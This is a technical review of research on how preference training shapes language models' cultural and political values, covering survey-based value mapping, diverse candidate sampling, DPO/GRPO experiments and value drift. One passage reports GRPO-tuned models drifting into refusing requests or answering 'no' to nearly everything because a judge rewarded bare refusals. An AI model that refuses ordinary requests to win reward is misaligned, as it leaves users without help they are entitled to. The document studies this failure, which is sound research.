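Researchers can also place a model on the Inglehart-Welzel map by giving it the survey questions used to build the map. Tao and colleagues did this in 2024 with five GPT models. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), all five landed in the secular-rational and self-expression quarter, near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. This matches what Zhang and colleagues found by a different method.

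Survey answers are nonetheless a poor substitute for observing ordinary responses. Zhang and colleagues cite Röttger and colleagues (2024), who showed that the values models express in surveys often differ from those in their open-ended responses. One reason is that a questionnaire forces a choice. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which repeats Tao and colleagues' procedure with newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, tells each model to return only a response value, without reasoning. A user who asks whether abortion is ever justifiable would more likely get several paragraphs on both sides. Most users also never ask such questions, and a model's rating of abortion from 1 to 10 doesn't show what it will write when somebody wants help talking to their mother.

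*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes concrete situations to the model and converts the probabilities of its answers to the survey's scales. These questions are closer to everyday life, but the model still picks from fixed answers. Annotators in a preference dataset judge free text, so evaluations of open-ended responses are more relevant to learning their preferences.

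### Newer models, and what models can write on request

The 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the evaluation on models released in 2026. Newer evidence suggests that models still converge on the same words. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers in 96 categories from 105 models, some as recent as Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 28 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of the answers.

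*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence on values. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 555 personal dilemmas that draw on seven religious traditions and one secular philosophical one. After the model's first answer, a simulated user pushed for the advice they wanted to hear. Two judge models then scored the conversation from −1, for advice that runs against the tradition's texts, to +1, for advice that a wise member of the tradition would endorse.

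When the prompt did not state the user's tradition, the models gave what the researchers describe as secular therapeutic advice, treating religious rulings as options and guilt as something to get rid of. Average scores for Sunni Islam and one other tradition were below zero. Adding one line saying that the user was a practising believer raised the score for Sunni Islam by half a point and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served traditions from 0.55 to 0.31.

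These scores measure fidelity to religious texts, which may not be what believers want. In one example, a practising Catholic asked about assisted dying for a terminally ill father. GPT-5.6 Terra first gave an answer in line with Catholic teaching. The user then asked it to set the faith aside, and it gave a careful secular analysis, for which one judge lowered the score from +1 to −1. A developer trying to learn users' preferences might well count the second answer as a success. One of the judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also one of the models tested.

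Even so, the large effect of one line of context shows that the newer models can give religious advice that they don't give by default. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), models also answered survey questions on behalf of other cultures, for particular countries and years. Zhang and colleagues likewise think their 21 models have learned about other values but express them only when something in the prompt calls for it.

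The prompts annotators write therefore affect which responses they can choose from. A devout annotator asking about grief will probably see religious replies if she mentions her faith, but probably not if she writes only "I'm struggling with a loss". Developers can also ask models for varied responses. When Zhang and colleagues told models to write four responses representing diverse values, without specifying which values, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%.

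## The central training experiments: one value at a time, with three kinds of candidate responses

Language models rarely give traditional responses by default, although they will write them on request. In experiments presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Zhang and colleagues tested how much this affects training. They kept the prompts and labelling rule fixed, varied only the source of the candidate responses, and measured how far each tuned model moved towards a chosen value.

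### The design

The prompts come from PRISM, a preference dataset published by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues in 2024. Its 1,500 annotators talked to language models, often about values. Zhang and colleagues chose it because a failure on most other datasets could easily have had other causes, such as unrepresentative annotators or prompts that have little to do with values. They used only the first message of each conversation, since PRISM's later candidates all come from the model the annotator preferred at the start. This left 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing.

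Each prompt had four candidate responses, and the researchers built three versions of the dataset:

- **One model:** Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the four responses independently at a temperature of one.
- **21 models:** The candidates were PRISM's original responses, which 21 different models wrote independently at a temperature of one. (These are not the 21 models whose values the researchers mapped, some of which are newer than PRISM.)
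- **NC sampling:** Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote four responses together, under an instruction to make them represent diverse values.

A GPT-4o judge then chose among the candidates, and its choices replaced those of PRISM's human annotators. In any one run it favoured a single pole, such as traditional values. It compared every pair of candidates in both orders and could declare a tie if the two expressed the value equally or if the value was irrelevant to both. Different verdicts in the two orders also counted as a tie. A candidate earned one point for each win and half a point for each tie. The candidate with the most points became the chosen response, and the other three became rejected responses. Ties for the top score were broken arbitrarily.

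The researchers applied prompt steering, SFT, DPO and GRPO to two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. For prompt steering, they gave the model ten random examples from the training set and told it to take the preferences in them into account. DPO and GRPO both started from the SFT model. DPO used three pairs per prompt, each with the chosen response and one of the rejected ones. In GRPO, the reward for a new response depended on whether the judge preferred it to a random candidate for the same prompt.

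Four values, three datasets, four methods and two models make 96 combinations. For each one, the same judge compared the tuned and original models' responses to the test prompts.

### Why tied candidates teach a model nothing about a value

DPO learns from differences between two responses to the same prompt. Han and colleagues analyse this by describing each response with a list of features, φ. In the simplest version of their setting, a response's probability depends on a weighted sum of its features. A single comparison then changes the weights in proportion to

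$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\big(\phi(y_w)-\phi(y_l)\big)$$

where u is the reward gap that the model currently implies between the chosen response and the rejected one. If one of the features is how religious a response is, and both responses are equally religious, that entry in the difference is zero. The comparison leaves the weight on religion exactly where it was. Han and colleagues accordingly restrict their theory to the directions in which the compared responses differ, because the data can't determine any others. In a real network the features overlap, so a lesson about tone may also affect religion, but only by accident.

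The judge still has to name a winner when all four candidates for the grieving user are secular. It does so arbitrarily, and over many prompts the longer reply wins about as often as the shorter one. For a pair labelled by the toss of a coin, the average DPO loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(u)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-u)$$

which is smallest at u = 0. At that point the tuned model gives the two responses the same relative probability as the original model did. Tied pairs therefore encourage the model to stay as it was.

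The effect on SFT is easier to put into numbers. Suppose that 4% of responses are traditional, whatever the prompt. A set of four then contains a traditional response 15% of the time, and a judge who always picks it produces training data in which 15% of the responses are traditional. A model that imitates these data perfectly goes from 4% traditional responses to 15%. If the other responses all tie with one another, its win rate is

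$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(q-p)$$

where p is the original share of traditional responses and q the new one. Here that is about 0.56. If 60% of sets contained a traditional response, the same model would reach about 0.78.

For the 8B model, SFT towards traditional values had a measured win rate of 0.495 with candidates from one model and 0.696 with NC sampling. The NC sampling result is fairly close to the prediction, but the one-model result is even lower than predicted. One possible reason is that Llama's few traditional responses cluster on certain prompts, where picking the best of four draws adds little. The calculation is rough, though, because the 15% and 60% are averages over many models and come from the survey's prompts, not PRISM's.

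GRPO depends less on the candidates, because the model generates new responses during training and can in principle produce a traditional one that the dataset lacks. But Zhang and colleagues drew only four samples per prompt, so a model that almost never gives a traditional response is unlikely to produce one that GRPO can reinforce.

### Asking for four different answers

In NC sampling, one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues compare this to determinantal point processes, probability models for choosing varied sets of items, and to voting methods that elect a committee to represent different groups. Their own version is much simpler, since they only instruct the model to represent diverse values. The model generates each response with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them.

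On the survey's 60 everyday prompts, this raised the share of sets with a survival response from 30% to 53%, while the share with a traditional response rose to 60%. It did not reduce coverage of secular-rational or self-expression values.

The example sets for "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" show the benefit and limits of the new instruction. With it, one of GPT-4o's responses suggests talking through the unfinished task, and another asks whether the user has considered giving it just five minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also offers to look at what the user is avoiding. But all four of Qwen's responses still agree to chat and differ only in their reasons for taking a break.

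If the same coverage applied to PRISM's prompts, about 820 of the 5,463 training prompts would have a traditional candidate under temperature sampling, and about 3,280 would under NC sampling. Even 820 prompts are a nontrivial amount of data, and a developer might get more out of them by discarding the prompts on which the judge found only ties, since those add noise without information. The experiments did not test this filter, so we don't know how much of the failure it could fix.

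Han and colleagues suggest another way to choose comparisons. A developer can generate many candidate responses for each prompt and send annotators only the most informative pairs, because generating responses is cheap compared with paying people to judge them. Han and colleagues prove that, for DPO, the choice of pairs affects the final model's performance through a single matrix, which records how much the comparisons reveal about each direction in which the model can change. Choosing pairs to improve this matrix required fewer labels than common selection methods, both on film reviews and on HH-RLHF.

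Combined with a large pool, this could show annotators rare natural responses without telling the model to diversify, but it wouldn't help on prompts that the model never answers traditionally. The most informative pairs also might not differ in values, because Han and colleagues assume one true reward for everyone and look for the pairs that best reveal it.

### The results

These are the win rates for the 8B model after SFT and DPO:

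| Value the judge favoured | One model | 21 models | NC sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 0.528 | 0.527 | 0.701 |
| Traditional | 0.489 | 0.563 | 0.812 |
| Self-expression | 0.676 | 0.632 | 0.958 |
| Survival | 0.509 | 0.616 | 0.808 |

Results for the 70B model were similar, with win rates of 0.640, 0.816, 0.871 and 0.852 under NC sampling. Both models learned far more from candidates written by a single model under the NC instruction than from candidates written by 21 models. NC sampling helped even with secular-rational and self-expression values, which ordinary candidates already express, because a model needs contrasting candidates to learn a preference. If all four responses are secular, neither a secular nor a devout annotator can express much of a preference between secular and religious values by choosing among them.

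SFT alone had lower win rates than DPO, but the kinds of candidate responses ranked in the same order. With NC sampling, SFT reached about 0.70 for traditional values and 0.74 to 0.78 for survival values, compared with 0.47 to 0.52 with one-model candidates. GRPO ranged from 0.546 to 0.884 with NC sampling. Prompt steering had the most uneven results, ranging from 0.428 for survival values to 0.862 for self-expression values with NC sampling.

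Zhang and colleagues summarise the fine-tuning results as a jump from near chance to around 70–90%, which is somewhat generous. Six of the 24 results with NC sampling are below 65%, and five of those six are for secular-rational values. The original models may already have been too secular to leave much room for improvement.

### How ties affect the win rate

A win rate of 0.5 could mean that the tuned model wins half the comparisons and loses the other half, or that nearly every comparison is a tie. The table of results doesn't separate the two, but one can estimate the share of ties from the standard errors. If a comparison scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and each of the 608 test prompts contributes one comparison, the share of ties is

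$$t = 4\big[m(1-m) - 608\,s^2\big]$$

where m is the win rate and s its standard error. With no ties, a win rate near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.02. The reported figure for the 8B model tuned by DPO towards traditional values on one-model candidates is only 0.005. For traditional and survival values, the formula gives approximately these results:

| Value and candidates | Tuned model wins | Tie | Original model wins |
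|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, one model | 2% | 94% | 4% |
| Traditional, 21 models | 13% | 87% | under 1% |
| Traditional, NC sampling | 63% | 37% | under 1% |
| Survival, one model | 13% | 76% | 11% |
| Survival, 21 models | 26% | 70% | 3% |
| Survival, NC sampling | 64% | 33% | 3% |

If the researchers made several comparisons per prompt, ties were rarer than this. On these estimates, the tuned models that scored 0.563 and 0.616 did not behave randomly. On most prompts the judge found no difference between their answers and the original model's, but when it did find one, it was nearly always in the intended direction. Training on candidates from 21 models changed the answers in the right way, but on too few prompts.

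### Did temperature sampling fail?

Zhang and colleagues' claim that standard methods cannot learn these values from temperature-sampled candidates is too strong for some runs. With candidates from 21 models, SFT, DPO and GRPO all scored between 0.60 and 0.65 for survival values. The standard errors are about 0.01, so chance can't explain these results. DPO also scored 0.676 for self-expression with candidates from one model.

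However, a win rate above 0.5 doesn't prove that a model learned from the labels. Training could also push a model towards self-expression whatever the judge preferred, for instance because the candidates are more effusive than the model's usual answers. Comparing the runs for opposite poles separates these effects. The judge answers the same question for both poles, so a model with a win rate of 0.40 for survival has one of 0.60 for self-expression. If the labels made no difference, the win rates of the two tuned models would add up to exactly 1. Any excess over 1 measures how far the labels pulled the models apart, up to a maximum of 1. For the 8B model the excess is:

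| Method | Traditional/secular: one model | 21 models | NC | Survival/self-expression: one model | 21 models | NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| SFT | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| DPO | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| GRPO | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

The measure supports the researchers' main claim more clearly than the separate win rates. For traditional versus secular-rational values, the 8B model learned almost nothing from candidates from one model, whatever the training method. For survival versus self-expression, DPO learned something from both kinds of temperature-sampled candidates, but NC sampling separated the poles at least three times as far. The 70B model shows the same advantage for NC sampling with every method on both dimensions.

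It also accounts for the one result that contradicts the claim that NC sampling always helps. When the researchers steered the 8B model towards survival values by prompting, NC examples gave a win rate of 0.428, against 0.494 for examples from 21 models. Both models moved towards self-expression, the opposite of what the judge had favoured, and the NC examples caused the larger shift. But the labels still had more influence with NC sampling. The self-expression win rate was 0.572 with survival examples and 0.770 with self-expression examples, compared with 0.506 and 0.545 when the examples came from the 21 models.

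The prompt itself probably contributed to the general shift. With examples from one model, the 8B model's self-expression win rate was 0.609 when the examples favoured self-expression and 0.599 when they favoured survival. The instruction to personalise its answers, or the presence of examples, apparently made the model more self-expressive regardless of which responses the judge had chosen. A developer who tested only examples favouring self-expression would have mistaken this for successful learning.

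### Different penalties in GRPO

The GRPO runs used different KL penalty strengths (β) for different datasets. For the 8B model, β was 0.1 for every value with NC sampling, but 0.4 in seven of the eight runs with temperature-sampled candidates. A stronger penalty could produce low win rates even if the candidates were equally good.

Zhang and colleagues used stronger penalties because the models otherwise became useless. When they trained for traditional or survival values on temperature-sampled candidates, the models tended to start refusing requests. With weak penalties, models trained on the 21-model candidates answered almost every statement with "no". Presumably the judge rated a bare refusal as more traditional than a helpful secular answer, and GRPO reinforced such refusals. The strong penalty was therefore needed partly because of the data.

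NC sampling also did better in the pairs of runs that used the same β. For traditional values at β = 0.1, the 8B model reached 0.827 with NC sampling and 0.512 with candidates from one model. At β = 0.05, the 70B model reached 0.794 and 0.616, respectively. For self-expression at β = 0.4, the 70B model reached 0.637 with NC sampling, 0.433 with one-model candidates and 0.501 with 21-model candidates. However, each GRPO run began from an SFT model trained on that run's candidates, so part of NC sampling's lead existed before GRPO started.

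DPO gives a cleaner comparison because β was 0.05 for all three kinds of candidates, except with the 70B model trained towards self-expression. The researchers raised β to 0.2 for that model after it began to produce counting sequences or repeat itself endlessly. This change does not affect the 8B results in the first table.

### Differences in length and style

The three datasets differ in style as well as in range of values. Zhang and colleagues print each tuned model's answer to "Is organic food better and healthier than GMOs?" Models trained on one-model candidates typically wrote long overviews with headings, lists of pros and cons and a balanced conclusion. Models trained on 21-model candidates wrote only a few sentences, and some began by saying that an assistant can't take a position. Models trained with NC sampling usually wrote a single paragraph from one point of view.

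Length alone can't explain the success of NC sampling, because the 21-model candidates are even shorter (PRISM capped them at 256 tokens) and the model learned much less from them. When the researchers tested this condition, they also applied that cap and PRISM's system prompt to both the original and the tuned model. This keeps the two models comparable but gives the 21-model win rates a different baseline from the others.

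One-sidedness is harder to rule out. An answer that argues for a single view usually expresses more of some value than a survey of all views, so a model could raise its win rate just by no longer balancing its answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because a preference for one-sided answers, whichever side they take, would not separate the opposite poles. But the models may have learned both to take sides and which side to take, and only the second is a preference about values.

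The design also leaves two possible causes unseparated. The NC instruction makes the model generate responses together and tells it to express values, and either might be enough to produce the benefit. A fourth dataset could have used independent responses, each written under an instruction to answer from a particular set of values. If models learned as well from these as from NC samples, the benefit would come from the instruction to express values and not from the negative correlation. This hardly matters to a developer who just wants better data, but it would matter to someone designing a better sampling method.

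### Using one judge for labelling and evaluation

The same GPT-4o judge labelled the training data and scored the results, which looks circular. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that the experiments test whether a method can learn the preferences expressed in its labels. Even if the judge's labels represent traditional values slightly inaccurately, a successful method should reproduce those inaccuracies and score well with the same judge.

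To check the judge, the researchers labelled 120 pairs of responses by hand, 40 from each dataset. The judge's labels matched theirs 85.8% of the time for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78.3% for survival versus self-expression, counting a pair as half a match when only one of the two labels was a tie. With so few pairs, these figures are uncertain by about six and seven percentage points.

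The defence works well for the negative result. If a model fails even by the standards of the judge that labelled its training data, the judge's misunderstanding of values can't explain the failure. But random labelling errors make any preference harder to learn, especially when the candidates are nearly alike, so training on the temperature-sampled candidates might have worked better with a more consistent judge.

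It protects the positive result less. Suppose the judge treats any response that mentions "respect for the natural order" as traditional. NC sampling is more likely to produce such phrases, the judge rewards them, the model learns to use them, and the judge rewards them again at the test. The win rate rises even if a devout reader would see none of her own values in the answer. Ratings by people who hold each value, or by a judge built on a different model, would help rule this out. The win rate also doesn't measure whether the answers are still accurate and helpful.

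Zhang and colleagues call the positive result comparatively weak for a different reason. Failure on two well-known dimensions is enough to show that standard data collection has a serious gap, but success on them doesn't show that NC sampling helps with other preferences. They are somewhat reassured that the candidate sets often contain values outside the Inglehart-Welzel scheme. But they asked for responses with diverse values and then tested values, so those responses may not offer the contrast needed by an annotator whose preferences concern humour or how bluntly an assistant should correct her.

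### Does prompted diversity produce stereotypes?

When a model writes a response for people with traditional values, it relies on what it associates with such people. The answers about organic food suggest that these associations can be crude. After DPO on NC candidates, the 8B model trained towards traditional values gave an answer that began "As a budget-conscious consumer" and then discussed the family's shopping. Thrift is closer to the definition of survival values than to that of traditional values, and the answer contains nothing about religion or authority. The 70B model trained with GRPO answered "From a conservative perspective" and defended genetically modified crops. The answer from the 70B model trained with DPO, also towards traditional values, mentioned "playing God" and leaned towards organic food.

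Each answer resembles something a real person might say, but the tuned models have little in common except that their answers state a viewpoint. They also adopt characters, though a user who wants an assistant to respect her faith hasn't asked it to pretend to be a believer, let alone to have a family. With prompt steering, the 8B model gave the same first sentence for traditional and self-expression values, describing a balanced diet as a journey of self-discovery. It had evidently learned a writing style from the examples more than a particular value.

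These are answers to a single question, so they can't show how common the problem is, but training could spread it. If the only religious reply to the grieving user is a caricature, a devout annotator may still prefer it to three secular ones, and training will then make the caricature more frequent. The preference dataset records her choice but not that she disliked the reply. Zhang and colleagues cite Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), who warn that language models standing in for human participants can misportray and flatten identity groups.

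When the researchers later collected choices from real people for their own dataset, Community Alignment, they changed the instruction so that the model would leave out openings such as "As a X" or "From Y perspective". For the first message in each conversation, they also replaced one of the four diverse responses with an ordinary default reply, so annotators could reject the other three. Removing the label from a stereotyped answer doesn't necessarily make its content less stereotyped, but it prevents annotators from choosing by the label alone. A stronger safeguard would be to include replies written by members of each group, or to let annotators say that none of the candidates suited them.

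### One set of values at a time

In every run, a judge with one consistent preference supplied all the labels. The methods could usually learn that preference if the candidates differed in the relevant way, and learned little if they didn't. Real groups will be harder to learn from. A devout annotator may pick a reply because it is shorter or answers the question better, and such choices add noise that the judge's labels didn't contain.

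Zhang and colleagues never mixed labels for opposite poles, so the results don't show what happens to a minority in pooled data. They regard learning each preference as a step towards pluralistic alignment and don't recommend deploying a model tuned for any one of the four values.

More varied candidates might even make things worse for a minority if a developer pools annotators' choices. Suppose 20% of annotators want the grieving user to get a religious reply, which the model gives 2% of the time. If every candidate is secular, annotators can't choose a religious reply, so training leaves the 2% roughly unchanged. If each set contains both kinds of reply, the pooled choices favour the secular one 80 to 20, and optimal training at β = 0.1 reduces the religious share from one reply in 50 to about one in 50 million.

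## Other controlled experiments: what changes a model's values during training

If the contrast between candidate responses determines how much a model's values change, preference training should leave those values almost unchanged when the responses express similar values and shift them when the responses express opposing ones. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested both predictions by recording the positions models took on contested topics during training.

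### SFT sets the first positions

Their questions came from PRISM, which also supplied the prompts for Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They selected 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At regular intervals during training, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The model's stance on a topic is the average of these estimates across the topic's questions. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. The measure shows which side an answer takes but not why, so religious and secular arguments against the death penalty count as the same stance.

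Bhatia and colleagues began with base models, which can continue a text but haven't yet learned to follow instructions. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, SFT on WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of tasks answered by an older OpenAI model, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

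The models had picked up the stances in their training data. About 72% of the WildChat examples about immigration were neutral, and most of the neutral ones sampled were refusals. In Alpaca, 67% of the examples about immigration supported it. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions on immigration.

### Standard preference data contain little contrast

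The researchers then trained these models further on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with three algorithms: DPO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO). PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't compare the model with its starting point. It trains the model to make the chosen response more probable per token than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

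Bhatia and colleagues report that this training caused "minimal to no value drift". They attribute this to the data, in which the chosen and rejected responses usually took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' explanation, although Bhatia and colleagues measured responses in existing datasets instead of generating new ones.

Some of their results were larger than "minimal" suggests. On UltraFeedback, PPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, more than SFT on Alpaca had raised support for immigration. Neutral answers fell by almost as much. This may be because UltraFeedback favours helpful answers over refusals, and a model that stops refusing usually gives a supportive answer. Training can therefore change a model's stance even if the preference pairs hardly differ in stance.

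### Training on opposite stances

To create a large gap, the researchers had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the dataset always marked the supporting response as chosen, and the other always marked the opposing one. Averaging their published results over the 11 topics gives these changes in the probability of the chosen stance:

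| SFT data and model | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, Llama 3B | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| WildChat, Llama 3B | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| WildChat, Qwen 4B | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| WildChat, Qwen 4B | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

(The paper prints identical changes for both Alpaca-trained models, to two decimal places on every topic. At least one set is presumably a mistake, so the table gives them once.)

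The benefit of contrast is clearest for DPO. On abortion, DPO raised support by 0.07 with UltraFeedback and by 0.84 with the constructed pairs. But for PPO and SimPO, UltraFeedback moved support for climate action at least as far as the constructed pairs did. Besides having larger gaps between paired responses, the constructed data differ from standard data in that every prompt concerns one of the tested topics and the labels always favour the same side. A dataset with equally large gaps but randomly assigned winners would have separated the effect of contrast from that of consistent labels.

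Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strongly reinforces a stance the model already leans towards but shifts the model only partway towards one it lacks. This fits the Qwen model, which gained 0.44 in support but only 0.23 in opposition. It doesn't fit the Llama model, whose opposition rose by more than 0.5 on five topics, including by 0.90 on abortion, and so must have become its usual stance on all five.

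They also conclude that PPO largely preserves the values set by SFT, and attribute this to the KL penalty. But PPO shifted the Alpaca-trained models towards opposition more than DPO did. This might be because of the answers those models already produced. PPO, like GRPO, can't reinforce an opposing answer that the model never produces, but the Alpaca-trained models produced at least some. On abortion, training on supporting responses lowered their opposition by 0.17, so it must have started at 0.17 or higher.

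Differences in learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, could also explain the ranking of the algorithms. The researchers followed published advice for each method, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. They tested other settings of β and of SimPO's margin but report no comparison at equal learning rates. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that DPO can learn a stance from contrasting pairs than that the other methods can't.

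### Mixing the answers of two groups

In each of these runs the labels favoured one side, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, instead mixed the answers of two opposed groups in one training set. They used OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions and answers from American opinion surveys, to compare Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

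Training used 25 rephrasings of each question in one half of the set. The other half was held back to test whether a preference generalised to new questions. The share of training examples with the first group's answer ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Each DPO pair contained one answer from each group, so the two answers differed as much as the groups' positions allowed.

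Three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B) were each trained in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT then both in either order. In the four paths with more than one stage, the earlier stages used a balanced mixture and only the last stage varied. The agreement score is the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer matches the first group's, out of those on which it matches either group's.

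With 60% Democratic answers in the last stage, Llama's agreement with Democrats was between 0.70 and 0.77 on every path except SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. Liu and colleagues call the excess over the training share amplification. Averaged over models, group pairs and mixtures, it was as follows, in percentage points:

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15 | −5 |
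| SFT, DPO | 17 | −7 |
| SFT, GRPO | 9 | −8 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4 | −10 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 13 | −9 |

A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 25. The negative figures mean that the model's answers to new questions were less one-sided than its training data, though it still agreed with a group more often when that group's share was larger.

The researchers repeated the party experiments with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and other random parts of training. At a given mixture, the standard deviation of the agreement score was typically between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the model and path. This is small compared with the change from near 0 to near 1 that the mixtures produced, but it can make the difference between two paths on a single model unclear.

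### Is this amplification?

Part of the effect arises because the score counts only the model's most probable answer. Suppose a model learns a 60–40 mixture perfectly and gives the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question. The Democratic answer is then always the most probable, so the model scores 1 although it hasn't exaggerated anything.

Liu and colleagues anticipated this and repeated the analysis with full probabilities, comparing the distribution of the model's answers with that of each group's survey answers. Amplification was smaller, especially for SFT, but remained. But this check has a similar flaw. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans say yes to a question, a model that says yes 60% of the time matches the Democrats exactly and again scores 1.

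Their more informative measure is confidence, which is 1 when a model puts all its probability on one answer and 0 when it spreads it evenly. With a balanced mixture, confidence was below 0.25 after SFT alone but about 0.7 after SFT and DPO. This fits the theory of pooled data, in which SFT reproduces the proportions in the data and DPO exaggerates them. Confidence can be high after DPO even when the mixture is balanced overall, because the examples for individual questions may be slightly uneven by chance. If 14 of a question's 25 examples favour one answer, the DPO optimum at β = 0.1 gives that answer a probability of about 92%.

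More seriously, the models may not have learned values at all. When the researchers listed the options in reverse order, agreement usually changed in the opposite direction, so more Democratic training data made the model's answers less Democratic. The models had apparently learned which option numbers to pick more than they had learned the views attached to them. This could also explain some of the spread to new questions, since the options run along a scale and a group may tend to choose the higher numbers. Changing only the wording of the instructions made little difference. The results are therefore good evidence about how training handles conflicting labels, but much weaker evidence about political or religious values.

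### Undoing an earlier preference

Liu and colleagues' experiments with training mixtures help explain why the values set by SFT persist in *Value Drifts*. They first used SFT to give Llama party preferences of different strengths, then trained it again on various mixtures of partisan examples. When 40% to 60% of the new examples were Democratic, a second round of SFT restored equal agreement with both parties from every starting point. A balanced round of DPO changed the models' preferences little.

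This difference follows from the two loss functions. On balanced data, SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each answer half the time, whatever it did before. DPO loss is lowest when the model keeps its starting odds, as with tied pairs. To bring a model back to even odds with DPO, the odds in the new labels against its favoured answer must equal its starting odds for that answer raised to the power β. At β = 0.1, a model that favours the Republican answer by 99 to 1 needs about 61% Democratic labels, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. The most Republican Llama model needed about 70% Democratic labels, while the most Democratic one crossed even odds at between 60% and 70% Republican labels.

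This supports the finding in *Value Drifts* that DPO tends to preserve what SFT has taught, but adds a second cause. *Value Drifts* attributes the persistence to paired responses that take similar stances, whereas here every pair contrasted the two groups and the preference survived because the labels cancelled out. Values might persist in ordinary pooled data for either reason. A second round of SFT also worked, which suggests that SFT's influence doesn't depend on its coming first, although its learning rate here was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO.

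GRPO had more trouble with extreme starting points. After SFT on only Republican answers, Llama kept giving Republican answers even when GRPO rewarded only Democratic ones. If all eight answers generated for a question were Republican, they earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. Reinforcement learning therefore needs contrast among the model's own answers, however well the developer designs the dataset. Less extreme models could usually return to equal agreement. Training that combined DPO and GRPO often failed. For example, when GRPO came last, OLMo failed from 8 of 11 starting points.

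### Stating the preference in the input

Opposite labels need not cancel out if the model knows whose preference each one expresses. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, give the model a scenario together with a stated preference, such as taking risks or avoiding them. Their method, preference-paired fine-tuning (PFT), trains on both sides of each conflict in the same step:

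$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PFT}} = -\lambda_+ \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, p^+) \;-\; \lambda_- \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, p^-)$$

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the opposing preferences, y⁺ and y⁻ are the responses that match them, and the λs are weights. Without p⁺ and p⁻ in the input, the model would have two contradictory targets for the same scenario and could only learn to split its probability between them.

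The researchers built a dataset of 4,652 value conflicts and tested whether models picked the option that fitted the stated preference. They compared PFT with prompting alone, SFT, DPO and two methods of controlling a model. Controllable preference optimisation (CPO) trains the model to respond to explicit control settings, and contrastive activation addition steers it by altering its internal activity while it answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, the percentages correct were:

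| Training | One preference | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 48.3 | 63.5 |
| SFT on the first side | 85.3 | 35.3 |
| SFT on the opposite side | 33.7 | 85.6 |
| SFT on both | 85.1 | 74.2 |
| DPO on both | 77.8 | 73.9 |
| CPO on both | 84.1 | 75.5 |
| PFT on both | 88.3 | 81.8 |

SFT on one side made this model worse at following the other, even when the prompt asked for it. Two-sided SFT largely fixed this, so most of the gain came from including both preferences and stating them. Activation steering was less effective, averaging about 63% whichever side it used. Averaged over the two preferences, PFT scored higher than two-sided SFT by 5 percentage points for this model, 15 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2 for Llama-3.1-8B. It scored higher than DPO by under 2 points for the two larger models. With equal weights, PFT and two-sided SFT minimise the same total loss, so any real difference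 between them must come from how training groups the examples.

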